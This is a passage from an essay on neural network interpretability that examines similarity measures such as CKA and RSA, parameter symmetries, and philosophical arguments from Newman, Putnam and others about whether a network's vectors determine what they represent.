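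Kornblith and colleagues also object that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to learn first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching those inputs can change what the network learns. They found that networks trained from different random starting weights had similar large principal components, and CCA discards the size of these components. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers across such networks, but the earlier measures could not. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a rescaling step inside many networks, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

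These are good reasons to prefer CKA for matching layers, but its invariances still differ from a network's symmetries, which vary between parts of the network. CKA ignores rotations, which suits the residual stream. In a ReLU layer, however, it ignores rotations that the weights cannot absorb, and its score can fall when single units are rescaled, even though the weights can absorb that change. In an attention head without RoPE, CKA between the old and new queries can fall well below 1 after a change that the keys cancel exactly.

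CKA also ignores the weights later applied to the activations. Activations at one point in the residual stream and a rotated copy of them have a CKA of 1, whether or not the later weights are adjusted to match the rotation.

The choice of measure can also change a scientific conclusion. Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* discusses a brain-imaging study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. Participants saw faces turned to five angles. The study tested whether neurons in this area each prefer a single angle or respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45° to the left and right. The data favoured the single-angle hypothesis under correlation distance, but did not distinguish between the two hypotheses under Euclidean distance.

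Grujičić argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms. The correlation distance ignores the average level of activity, so using it to explain how a system recognizes objects assumes that later stages respond to the pattern across units and not the overall level. Euclidean distance also reflects differences in level. According to Grujičić, researchers who compare networks with brains seldom test which of these properties the later stages use, so a high RSA score leaves it unclear which mechanism the two systems share. One test would be whether networks that score as similar on a given measure also make similar errors. Intervening on the activity would give better evidence, and this is fairly easy in an artificial network, where an engineer can change the overall level of activity in a layer and see whether the output changes. The argument therefore weakens a score reported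 alone more than one backed by an intervention.

### The same function with different geometries

Rescaling a single unit was enough to lower the two-unit network's similarity to the original. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, September 2026) works out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. It considers only parameter symmetries in the strict sense and describes the geometry using the table of dot products between activation vectors.

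They prove that the symmetries they consider affect the activations through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

- *Scaling* multiplies a unit's activations by a constant, as in rescaling and sign flips.
- *Duplication* replaces a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight. Two copies of unit A with outgoing weights of 1 do the same work as one copy with a weight of 2.
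- *Addition* brings in new units that have no net effect on the output, such as a unit with an outgoing weight of zero.

Each unit adds to the dot-product table the product of its activations for each pair of inputs. Duplicating a unit doubles its contribution, and scaling its activations by 10 multiplies its contribution by 100. An added unit can contribute a pattern that is irrelevant to the output. Theiss and colleagues therefore split the table into an essential part, from features the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from features the network could lose without changing the function.

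They then ask how similar the table can become to a fixed reference table, such as one recorded from a brain. For ReLU and similar nonlinearities, the range of possible correlations grows as the hidden layer gets wider, until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), those limits are 1 and −1 for every reference table. Reaching them takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum for the network's function, where P is the number of inputs, which is 44 extra units for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100. Inputs are typically affinely independent when they outnumber the input dimensions by no more than one. Images have thousands of pixels, so studies that use a few hundred images can easily meet this condition.

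Theiss and colleagues used XOR, a task where the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six two-unit ReLU solutions. These fell into two families that solve the task with different functions, and the dot-product tables of the two families were almost uncorrelated. They then took one of the solutions and added a unit with a feature from the other family and an outgoing weight of zero. By duplicating this unit and scaling up the copies, they moved the table towards that of the other family without changing the function. Two wider networks built this way could compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, or compute different functions but have highly correlated tables.

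The wide networks were constructed, not trained, so they show what is possible, not what training usually produces. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions that single out one geometry. Among the weight settings that their symmetries connect, they select those that minimize the sum of squared weights and biases. At this minimum, the auxiliary part disappears, and each essential feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Under further conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, every setting that reaches the minimum has the same table, however wide the hidden layer is.

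The two-unit network also meets these conditions. The squares of its weights and biases add up to 10, and scaling unit A up tenfold raises the sum to about 303. Multiplying A's activations by 1.07 and B's by 0.84 gives the smallest possible sum, about 9.76. When the sum is at its minimum, a network's function also determines its distances.

It is unclear how closely real networks follow this rule. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, pushes networks towards it, but training may stop well short of the minimum. Theiss and colleagues describe their work as theoretical. They don't claim to cover every pair of weight settings that compute the same function, and they leave out equivalences that span several layers. Their result is still a strong reason not to infer a shared function from a high similarity score alone, particularly in wide networks.

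### One rotation between separately trained transformers

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) claims that the residual streams of transformers with different random starting weights differ mainly by a single rotation. The paper is a May 2026 preprint by one independent researcher and is not known to have passed peer review.

McCann used two kinds of model. One was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences with three types of bracket. The other was Pythia-70m, a public language model with 71 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. McCann used nine versions of Pythia-70m, trained from different starting weights. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one version and applied it to another, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of activations.

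The main score was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. McCann also measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated between versions on the same text. The bracket models in the table shared their input and output weights.

| Test | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
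|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rotation clearly helps. Explained variance recovers almost completely, but only 15% to 51% of Pythia's features, depending on the layer, reach a correlation above 0.5. The correlations are the better test of whether the versions have the same features, because explained variance can be high even when the features don't match. For the bracket models, McCann found that the autoencoder reproduced 94% to 98% of the variation even in random noise with a matching mean and covariance (the pattern of variation within and between coordinates).

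McCann also reports that the fitted rotations look like random draws from all possible rotations. For Pythia, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the theoretical value for random rotations is 32.00. An autoencoder's encoder reads features from the activations, and its decoder writes them back. If the rotations are random, it is hard to explain why the decoder directions from two versions of Pythia already matched closely before any rotation, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among a few thousand directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann argues that the decoders line up but the encoder reads from a rotated frame. However, the decoder writes in the same coordinates that the encoder reads, so a rotation should affect both. If the autoencoders started from the same random weights, that might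 explain the match.

Even if the rotation is real, it isn't the compensated rotation of a single network. McCann searched for a combination of known parameter symmetries, including rotation of the residual stream, that would turn one bracket model's weights into another's. The best results had a maximum mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30 in the weights, far above the limit of 0.001 that McCann set in advance. Predictions from one model about the effect of removing a component correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects in another. The models behaved almost identically on the task, but the search found no symmetry that made their weights equivalent.

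The evidence on steering is also incomplete. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. McCann moved steering vectors between models without rotating them, and in Pythia all three vectors had larger effects on the other versions' outputs than on the original's. This is evidence that unrotated vectors don't transfer reliably, but the experiment didn't test whether rotating them would fix the problem. The largest model in the study is very small by current standards, and McCann leaves tests on models with 10 billion or more parameters to future work.

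### What a similarity score compares

CKA compares two matrices of activation vectors. These vectors are vehicles, and neither matrix contains their targets. The same is true of RSA, Procrustes and CCA when researchers use them to compare two networks. Matching the rows by input establishes only that the same input produced both vectors in each pair. If the input is a photograph of an orange, one vector could represent the orange's shape and the other its texture, as Grujičić points out in discussing matches between networks and brains.

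For example, if two language models have identical rings of vectors for the days of the week, the CKA between the rings is 1, and it stays 1 if we reinterpret one ring as representing musical notes.

Unlike hidden units, output units have meanings that the network's designers chose. Klabunde and colleagues note that this makes measures of representational similarity unsuitable for comparing outputs. If one image classifier is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, their outputs differ only in which unit has the value 1, so a measure that ignores the order of the units would treat them as equivalent.

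Researchers can also use RSA to compare a network with the world, for example by correlating the distances between its vectors for cities with the real distances between the cities. The score measures how well one interpretation preserves distance, but the researchers have already supplied that interpretation by matching each vector to a city.

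## What stays open about the target when the vehicle is completely known?

Suppose an engineer has a complete record of a network, with every weight, every activation and one fixed set of coordinates for each layer. The parameter symmetries that connect this network to equivalent ones no longer matter, because the engineer has settled on one version. For the idealised ring of days, the engineer knows exactly where the seven vectors v₀ to v₆ lie, but can still ask what they stand for.

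An interpretation fits the structure if a relation V holds between two vectors exactly when a relation H holds between their targets. The number of interpretations that fit depends on what we keep fixed. We can keep the days of the week as the targets and "is the day after" as H, and vary only which day each vector stands for. We can also let the vectors stand for something other than days, or even choose H freely.

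### Reassigning the days

There are 7! = 5,040 ways to pair seven vectors with seven days. Suppose the only requirement is that neighbouring vectors stand for neighbouring days. Then v₀ can stand for any of the seven days, and v₁ can stand for either of that day's neighbours. These two choices fix the rest, because v₂ must take the next day in the same direction, and so on round the ring. This gives 7 × 2 = 14 pairings. In half of them the week runs backwards, as when v₀ is Monday, v₁ is Sunday and v₂ is Saturday.

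If the pairing must also preserve direction, so that the next vector anticlockwise stands for the next day, v₁ has only one option and 7 pairings remain. These are the natural interpretation and its six shifts. Requiring the pairing to preserve more facts about calendar order, such as which day comes three days after which, rules out none of these 7, since every shift preserves those facts.

The seven pairings all fit because the week has automorphisms, which are maps from a structure onto itself that preserve all its relations. Shifting every day forward by one is an automorphism of "is the day after". If two interpretations f and g both fit, we can map each day to its vector under f, then map that vector to its day under g. Both steps preserve the relation, so the combined map is an automorphism of the week. The number of interpretations that fit therefore equals the number of automorphisms,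 as long as at least one fits. Twelve months in a regular ring have 12 order-preserving pairings out of 479,001,600. Seven sizes arranged from smallest to largest have only one, because no rearrangement preserves "is larger than".

Uneven spacing can also leave only one pairing of towns with vectors. Suppose a 360 km ring road connects seven towns, with gaps of 40, 45, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60 km in that order, and seven vectors lie on a circle with matching gaps in degrees. Any rotation or reflection would match some gap with one of a different size, so only one pairing preserves the distances. If six of the gaps were equal and one was wider, a reflection that swapped the two ends of the wide gap would also preserve them.

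| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings that fit, out of 5,040 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,040 |
| Adjacency on a regular ring | 14 |
| Adjacency and direction on a regular ring | 7 |
| Distances on a ring with one wider gap | 2 |
| Distances on a ring with seven different gaps | 1 |

Uneven spacing between vectors helps determine which target each one represents only if the targets are unevenly spaced too. The average vectors for the days in Llama-3.1-8B are unevenly spaced, but the days follow one another every 24 hours. No pairing of vectors with days preserves these distances exactly, and looking for the pairing that distorts them least doesn't single one out, because shifting the days leaves the time between the targets of any two vectors unchanged. All seven shifts therefore distort the distances equally.

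A difference among the targets can break the tie between pairings if the vectors reflect that difference. For example, suppose the vectors for Saturday and Sunday both lay slightly above the plane of the ring. If an interpretation had to preserve the difference between weekdays and weekends as well as the order of the days, only one pairing of vectors with days would fit.

### Other things with the same structure

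Even if only one pairing between the vectors and the towns fits, the vectors may not stand for towns. A machine might repeat a 360-second cycle of seven steps, with gaps of 40, 45, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60 seconds. The seven vectors would match the machine's steps exactly as well as they match the towns. An irregular structure can therefore leave only one possible pairing within each domain without determining which domain the vectors represent.

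Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, defines two systems as having the same structure when there is an isomorphism between them. Their members and relations need not have anything else in common. Newman's example is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, as are B and D. Four dots on a circle can map this group, with neighbouring dots standing for people who know each other.

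Seven people whose acquaintances form a ring could be matched to the ring of vectors in 14 ways, because acquaintance has no direction. The note letters A to G form a ring with a direction, as the days of the week do, so the notes and the days can each be matched to the vectors in seven ways that preserve direction. If we allow both as targets, there are 14 such interpretations, and every further directed cycle of seven adds seven more.

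A more detailed structure is less likely to match an unrelated domain by chance. Many things come in cycles of seven, but few have the particular gaps of the ring road. A chance match is still possible, as when Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Detail also doesn't help distinguish domains that resemble each other for a reason. An accurate map of the ring road has the same pattern of gaps as the road, however many towns we add, so vectors that match one will match the other.

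### Relations constructed to fit

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman objected that any collection of things can have any given structure, provided it has the right number of members. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

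For example, suppose three vectors x, y and z lie on a line from left to right, and let V be the relation "lies to the left of". V holds for the pairs (x, y), (x, z) and (y, z). Let x stand for Peru, y for a candle and z for the Moon, and define H as the relation that holds for (Peru, candle), (Peru, Moon) and (candle, Moon), and for no other pairs. Then V holds between two of the vectors exactly when H holds between their targets.

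This method works for any number of things and any one-to-one pairing. We choose the pairing first and then let H hold between two things exactly when V holds between their vectors. For the days of the week, all 5,040 pairings then fit. Only 7 fitted before because we had fixed H as "is the day after".

Newman calls relations like H "fictitious", meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He answers the objection that H is just a list of pairs and not a real relation among Peru, a candle and the Moon by arguing that real relations with the right pattern are also easy to find. Suppose we name four objects a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that connects a to each of the others but connects no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that does this. Similarly, if someone says "Peru, candle, Moon" aloud, "was mentioned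 before" is a real relation with the same pattern as H.

To exclude these relations, we would have to separate important relations from trivial ones. Newman thinks this is impossible if all we know about a relation is which things it connects, as in Russell's theory. He concludes that Russell must allow us direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as nearness in space and time.

Some claims about structure are nontrivial despite Newman's result. Newman says that the important ones concern a definite relation, given in advance. One example is the claim that a language model's vectors for the days of the week follow calendar order. This claim would have been false if Engels and colleagues had found the days in some other order.

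Hilary Putnam's permutation argument applies a similar idea to language. Suppose we reinterpret English so that "Monday" refers to Thursday and "Thursday" refers to Monday. Swapping two days is not one of the seven shifts, so it doesn't preserve "is the day after". But we can reinterpret that phrase too, so that it relates Tuesday to Thursday instead of Monday, with matching changes for the other days. "Tuesday is the day after Monday" then remains true. If we treat every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of our sentences cannot determine what our words refer to. In the version in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, "cat" might apply to cherries. Putnam thought this conclusion was absurd and presented it as a consequence of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is the way it is independently of how we think about it. According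 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he eventually rejected the argument.

### Which relations should count?

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, replies that those who worry that correspondences are too easy to find misapply a notion of isomorphism from set theory. A bare set has no relations among its members, so an isomorphism between two sets preserves only the number of members. In most other parts of mathematics, we must specify the relations before asking whether two structures are isomorphic.

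Isaac's example compares the natural numbers with the fractions. We can pair them one to one, so they are isomorphic as sets. But they are not isomorphic when ordered by size, because another fraction lies between any two fractions, while no natural number lies between 2 and 3. Someone could rearrange the fractions to copy the order of the natural numbers, but this would not show that the two match in order of size. According to Isaac, Putnam made this kind of mistake when he later argued that every physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple type. Putnam obtained the match by defining the system's states to suit the computation.

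Isaac contrasts this with the work of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the wiring from the eye carried the structure of a scene to these cells, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then a slide pushed too far into the projector cast a moving line across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to discover the relevant features among those that could affect the cells, and could not just define features that would match. Isaac therefore asks for a reason to expect a correspondence, such as a mechanism that produces it, as well as the correspondence itself.

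Another reply is that the world itself makes some relations more natural than others, and only the natural ones count. Isaac attributes this view to David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). On Isaac's own account, the relations that count are the ones that investigators have already accepted as candidates, given their methods and subject. This account doesn't give any relations a special status in nature.

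Both replies exclude the relation among Peru, the candle and the Moon that we defined as a list, but neither reduces the seven interpretations of the ring to one. "Is the day after" is a natural relation that an investigator can choose in advance, and all seven shifts preserve it. The replies also don't determine whether the ring represents days or notes, since the order of the notes is just as natural as the order of the days. A musicologist who decided beforehand to test for the notes A to G would find as good a match as someone who tested for the days. Isaac's reply explains why reporting a correspondence is informative, but the investigator's choice of relations isn't a fact about what the network represents.

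A stricter reply is to count only relations that affect how the system works. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and these differences happen to match a relation among things in the person's surroundings. The colours don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

### Colour terms and word statistics

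An early study of colour words shows how hard it can be to tell which domain a language model's vectors match. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the vectors for colour terms in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA had the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. These text-only models are small by current standards.

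They placed the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances correspond to perceived differences. Using a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, they placed each of the 18 most common terms at the average position of the samples given that name. To get a vector for each term, they put it into simple sentences like "the skirt is red" and averaged the model's activations. They used RSA to compare the two tables of similarities.

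The best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space, and the best layer of ELECTRA had 0.23. A correlation of 0.24 means that the two tables put two pairs of colours in the same order of similarity about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given colour words without a sentence, but in that condition the average scores across layers were near zero for BERT and ELECTRA.

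When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the positions of the colours at random, no significant correlation remained, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But 18 terms can be paired with 18 colours in about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ways, so random shuffles show only that the ordinary pairing fits better than a typical one. Some other pairing could still fit equally well.

They also tested simple word statistics without a language model, measuring how strongly each colour term tended to occur near every other word in a large collection of web text.

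| Source of the vectors | Rank correlation with colour space |
|---|---|
| Word statistics, within one word | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Word statistics, within two words | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Word statistics, within three words | 0.17 |
| fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word | 0.23 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models capture the colour space markedly better than simple models. On this measure, however, BERT's best layer is only 0.01 ahead of fastText, and its average over all layers is 0.19. The advantage was somewhat larger when they used a linear map to predict each colour's position from the vectors. BERT then scored at most 0.76 and ELECTRA at most 0.78, against 0.72 for fastText, where the score is the share of variance explained beyond a control with shuffled colours.

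Williams uses the study to illustrate two ways vectors could match colours without representing them. The match could be a coincidence, which the shuffling makes unlikely. It could also be a by-product of a match with something else. A model might rely only on vectors that match the statistics of colour words, and those statistics might themselves match the colours.

Exact correspondences guarantee such a by-product. Let S be a relation among words, such as occurring in similar contexts. Suppose V holds between two vectors exactly when S holds between the corresponding words, and S holds between two words exactly when H holds between the colours they name. Then V holds between two vectors exactly when H holds between the corresponding colours. Partial matches like those in this study do not always carry over this way, but the scores for word statistics show that words and colours are linked.

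Another result suggests that the vectors depend on how people use the words. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. In these phrases, the colour word usually doesn't describe how anything looks.

### Testing which correspondence a model uses

To find out whether a model relies on a match with the world or with word statistics, Williams asks whether later processing in the model responds to the relations among the vectors, and whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match that particular target.

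Some evidence suggests that processing can respond to such relations. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which language models had to name the capital of a country. At certain layers, the models seemed to turn a country into its capital by adding a vector. The researchers extracted the vector that turned Poland into Warsaw and added it while a model was processing other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that a model might work out the step from France to Paris and then apply the same step to Poland, although he calls this speculative.

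Even if a model uses the step from country to capital, the vectors could match either the actual relation between countries and their capitals or the statistical relation between names that often occur together. The two usually agree, but not always. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". An engineer could adjust the vectors to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

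The result would also depend on what counts as good performance. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gives a false answer but correctly predicts what people are likely to write. He argues that a model's training determines which standard applies. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whereas later training on human ratings can reward it for true answers. Still, a model trained only to predict words might represent the world in order to predict them.

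In the closest experiment Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true location, the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. Pushing the activations towards the true location helped slightly. This is good evidence that the models used these directions. But Williams points out that both models had only been trained to predict words, so the researchers should have measured the probability of the answers rather than their truth. They also didn't test whether a closer match to word statistics would have had a larger effect. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the models used a match with geography or with patterns in text.

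### Two proposals for fixing the target

The two main proposals are that the target depends on how the system uses the representation, or on the representation's causal history. If use determines the target, v₀ stands for Monday because the system does its tasks well only when v₀ goes with Monday. An interpretation that shifts every day by one fails, even though it preserves the order. If causal history determines the target, a representation stands for the source its history leads back to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence, but who can still refer to him because the name's history of use leads back to him. They argue that the words in a model's training text also have such histories, which may be enough for the model's own words to refer, but they do not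 discuss its internal vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, combine the two ideas for internal states. To represent something, a state must carry information about it, possibly through a long chain that runs through human writers, and training must have preserved the state because carrying that information was useful. Both proposals rely on facts missing from the engineer's record of the network. The record shows which input produces v₀, but not that people use that input as a name for Monday or why training favoured v₀. Even with those facts, it can be hard to say whether v₀ stands for the day or for the word "Monday", because the chain from the day to the vector passes through the word.

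## Does an arbitrary basis make it indeterminate what a network represents?

An engineer can write a transformer's residual stream in many sets of axes and adjust the weights to keep the network's behaviour the same. One might argue from this freedom that no direction in the stream stands for anything in particular. For the idealised ring of days, the argument would go as follows.

1. If we turn the axes by a seventh of a circle and make the matching changes to the weights, the network behaves as before.
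2. Before the turn, the vector with coordinates (1, 0) stands for Monday. After the turn, the vector with coordinates (1, 0) stands for Tuesday.
3. No fact about the network makes either set of axes the correct one.
4. So no fact determines whether (1, 0) stands for Monday or Tuesday.

The first three steps can all be true. The argument doesn't depend on rings, because for any direction, some rotation lines up the first axis with it. So if the argument works for the days, it also works for everything else in the stream.

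This argument is a reconstruction, since no published work seems to defend it in this form. The closest statement may be in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which discusses a hidden layer with no nonlinearity. An engineer can rotate such a layer and undo the rotation in the next one, so "an individual neuron could represent any arbitrary feature" while the output stays the same. This claim is about which neuron carries a feature and doesn't settle what the feature is about. Two related ideas also concern where a network encodes information rather than what the information is about. The theory that Elhage and colleagues set out to test implies that the residual stream's axes are no more likely to encode information than random directions. *Soft Matching Distance* uses the name "arbitrary basis hypothesis" for the idea that two networks may learn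 similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes.

Engineers use the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the neurons or directions that represent it, which makes the two easy to confuse. An online essay, *What the hell is a representation anyway*, recommends asking separately what a vision model represents, such as dogs or only fluffy-looking things, and how it does so, such as with single neurons or with directions that run across many neurons. An arbitrary basis bears directly only on the second question.

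### Carrying the interpretation along

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because (1, 0) refers to different vectors under the old and new axes. If a publisher rotates the grid on a map, square C4 might contain Lyon instead of Paris, but the dot for Paris still represents Paris.

An engineer who loads rotated weights into a computer changes the numbers in memory as well as the notation, and the activations that used to accompany Monday now accompany Tuesday. But this is a difference between two networks. The activation (1, 0) can stand for Monday in the original network and Tuesday in the rewritten one without being unclear in either, just as "gift" means poison in German without its English meaning being unclear.

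We can put this more exactly. Let h(x) be the activation vector that the network produces for the input x, and let f be the interpretation, so that the target for this input is f(h(x)). A compensated change g turns each vector h(x) into gh(x). To interpret a vector in the rewritten network, we first undo g and then apply f, so the new interpretation is f∘g⁻¹. The target for x is then

(f∘g⁻¹)(gh(x)) = f(g⁻¹gh(x)) = f(h(x)),

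which is the same as before.

For example, in the original network, the input "Tuesday" produces (0.62, 0.78), and f assigns Tuesday to that vector. In the rewritten network, the same input produces (1, 0). Undoing the turn takes (1, 0) back to (0.62, 0.78), so the new interpretation assigns Tuesday to (1, 0).

Reinterpretation instead keeps h as it is and replaces f with another map, such as one that shifts each day forward by one. The input "Tuesday" still produces (0.62, 0.78), but this vector now stands for Wednesday. To show that a target is indeterminate, one would need two interpretations that fit the same vectors in the same network equally well. Turning the axes doesn't provide them, because it changes the vectors and the interpretation together.

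A defender of the original argument might ask why we should interpret the rewritten network with f∘g⁻¹ rather than f. Under f, the input "Tuesday" would produce a state that stands for Monday, but the network still answers "Thursday" when asked which day comes two days after Tuesday. An account based on use therefore favours f∘g⁻¹. So does an account based on causes, because the word "Tuesday" now produces the state (1, 0). An account based on distances between vectors can't distinguish the two interpretations, since both preserve the order of the week, but it couldn't distinguish f from a shifted version of f in the original network either.

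Turning the axes doesn't change how many interpretations fit the network, as long as g preserves the relations that the account relies on. If seven fit the original network, we can carry each of them across in the same way, and exactly seven will fit the rewritten one.

### Four combinations of basis and target

A target can be open or settled whether the basis is arbitrary or fixed. In each example below, a target is open if several interpretations fit the facts given.

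| Basis | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Open | The regular ring of days in the residual stream, if we require only that the next vector stands for the next day |
| Arbitrary | Settled | Seven vectors in the residual stream with the same unequal gaps as the towns on a ring road, if we know that they stand for those towns and that distances must match |
| Fixed | Open | Seven ReLU units, each active for a different day, if we require only that the next unit stands for the next day |
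| Fixed | Settled | The output units of an image classifier, whose designers decided which unit stands for "cat" and which for "dog" |

In the ring-road example, an engineer can rotate the stream as freely as in the ring of days. But only one pairing of vectors with towns preserves the distances, and it is the same pairing in every set of axes.

An engineer can reorder or rescale the seven ReLU units but not rotate them, so suppose we fix one order and one scale. Let each unit excite the next one round the ring. Everyone now means the same unit by "unit 1", but we can't tell from the connections whether it stands for Monday or Thursday, because the week can start at any of the seven units and match the connections equally well.

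Statisticians have long known of a similar problem in factor analysis, where the hidden factors can be rotated freely until constraints fix one rotation. Peeters (2026) explains in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factors remain uncertain and non-unique even after the rotation is fixed.

We can see why from a case with only one factor, where there is nothing to rotate. Suppose a pupil's mark on each of two tests equals the pupil's ability plus some error, and the marks are 5 and 7. The ability could be 6, with errors of −1 and 1, or 5, with errors of 0 and 2. Two marks can't determine three unknowns, and each additional test adds another unknown error. With many tests, the errors tend to average out, and Peeters proves that the factors become determinate as the number of measurements approaches infinity.

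This indeterminacy concerns what value the source had, whereas target indeterminacy concerns what a vehicle stands for, so the two are analogous, not identical. The analogy is still relevant to neural networks because, as Peeters points out, the factor model can also be read as a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them.

### When a rotation is a shift of days

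The choice of axes doesn't affect the ring's target, but the ring's own symmetry does. Let a be an automorphism of the seven vectors, such as the map that moves each vector to the next one anticlockwise. Let f be an isomorphism from the vectors to the days. We can now build a map from days to days in three steps: go from a day to its vector, apply a, and go from the resulting vector to its day. In symbols, this map is

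s = f∘a∘f⁻¹.

Each step preserves the order, so s is an automorphism of the week. If a takes v₀ to v₁, then s takes Monday to Tuesday by way of v₀ and v₁.

Conversely, if s is an automorphism of the week, then f⁻¹∘s∘f is an automorphism of the vectors. The two constructions undo each other, so each automorphism of the vectors corresponds to exactly one automorphism of the days. The equation also gives f∘a = s∘f, which means that turning the ring by one step and then interpreting it gives each vector the same day as interpreting it first and then shifting the week.

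This exact matching requires each day to have a single vector. Suppose instead that each day had two interchangeable vectors. Swapping Monday's two vectors would then preserve every relation among the vectors without changing any day. There would be 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose which pairs to swap and 7 ways to rotate the ring, so the vectors would have 896 automorphisms, while the week would still have only 7. Each shift of the week would correspond to 128 automorphisms of the vectors.

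An automorphism of the ring relates vectors within one network, whereas a parameter symmetry relates two settings of the weights. The two are easy to confuse here because the ring is regular. When the engineer turns the axes by a seventh of a circle, the seven vectors have the same seven pairs of coordinates as before, but each pair now belongs to a different day. If the engineer had turned the axes by 20° instead, none of the new pairs would match an old one, and it would not look as if Monday's vector had become Tuesday's.

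We can distinguish a change of coordinates from a shift of days by checking whether the later weights have changed to match. Suppose a network answers questions like "Which day comes two days after Tuesday?", and its later layers get the day only from the ring. One later unit starts with weights (1, 0) in the plane of the ring.

| What changes | Vector for "Tuesday" | Unit's weights | Unit's reading | Answer |
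|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.62, 0.78) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | Thursday |
| Vectors and later weights | (1, 0) | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | Thursday |
| Vectors only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Wednesday |
| Interpretation only | (0.62, 0.78) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | Thursday |

If the later layers are adjusted to compensate for the change, the input "Tuesday" has the same effect as before and its vector still represents Tuesday. Without that adjustment, the later layers treat "Tuesday" as they used to treat "Monday". If what a vector represents depends on how later layers use it, the vector for "Tuesday" now represents Monday. If it depends on what causes the vector, the vector still represents Tuesday and the later layers make a mistake. Either way, the network behaves differently because something in it has changed, whereas reinterpreting its vectors would not change any number in the network.

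In one kind of network, a rotation leaves behaviour the same even if the later weights are not adjusted to compensate. Suppose a network takes the names of two days and outputs only whether they are neighbours. It computes the dot product of their vectors, which is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. If an engineer changes only the weights that produce the vectors, so that the whole ring turns by one step, both vectors turn together. Every dot product therefore stays the same, and so does the network's output for every pair of days.

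In this network, a parameter symmetry does act on the ring as one of its automorphisms. The later processing depends on how far apart two days are but not on which days they are, so it fits all seven shifts equally well. An account based only on later use would therefore leave the target undetermined, but one that also included causes would not, because the word "Monday" still produces v₀ and not v₁. The symmetry is evidence of indeterminacy here because the later weights needed no adjustment, whereas in a compensated change they do.

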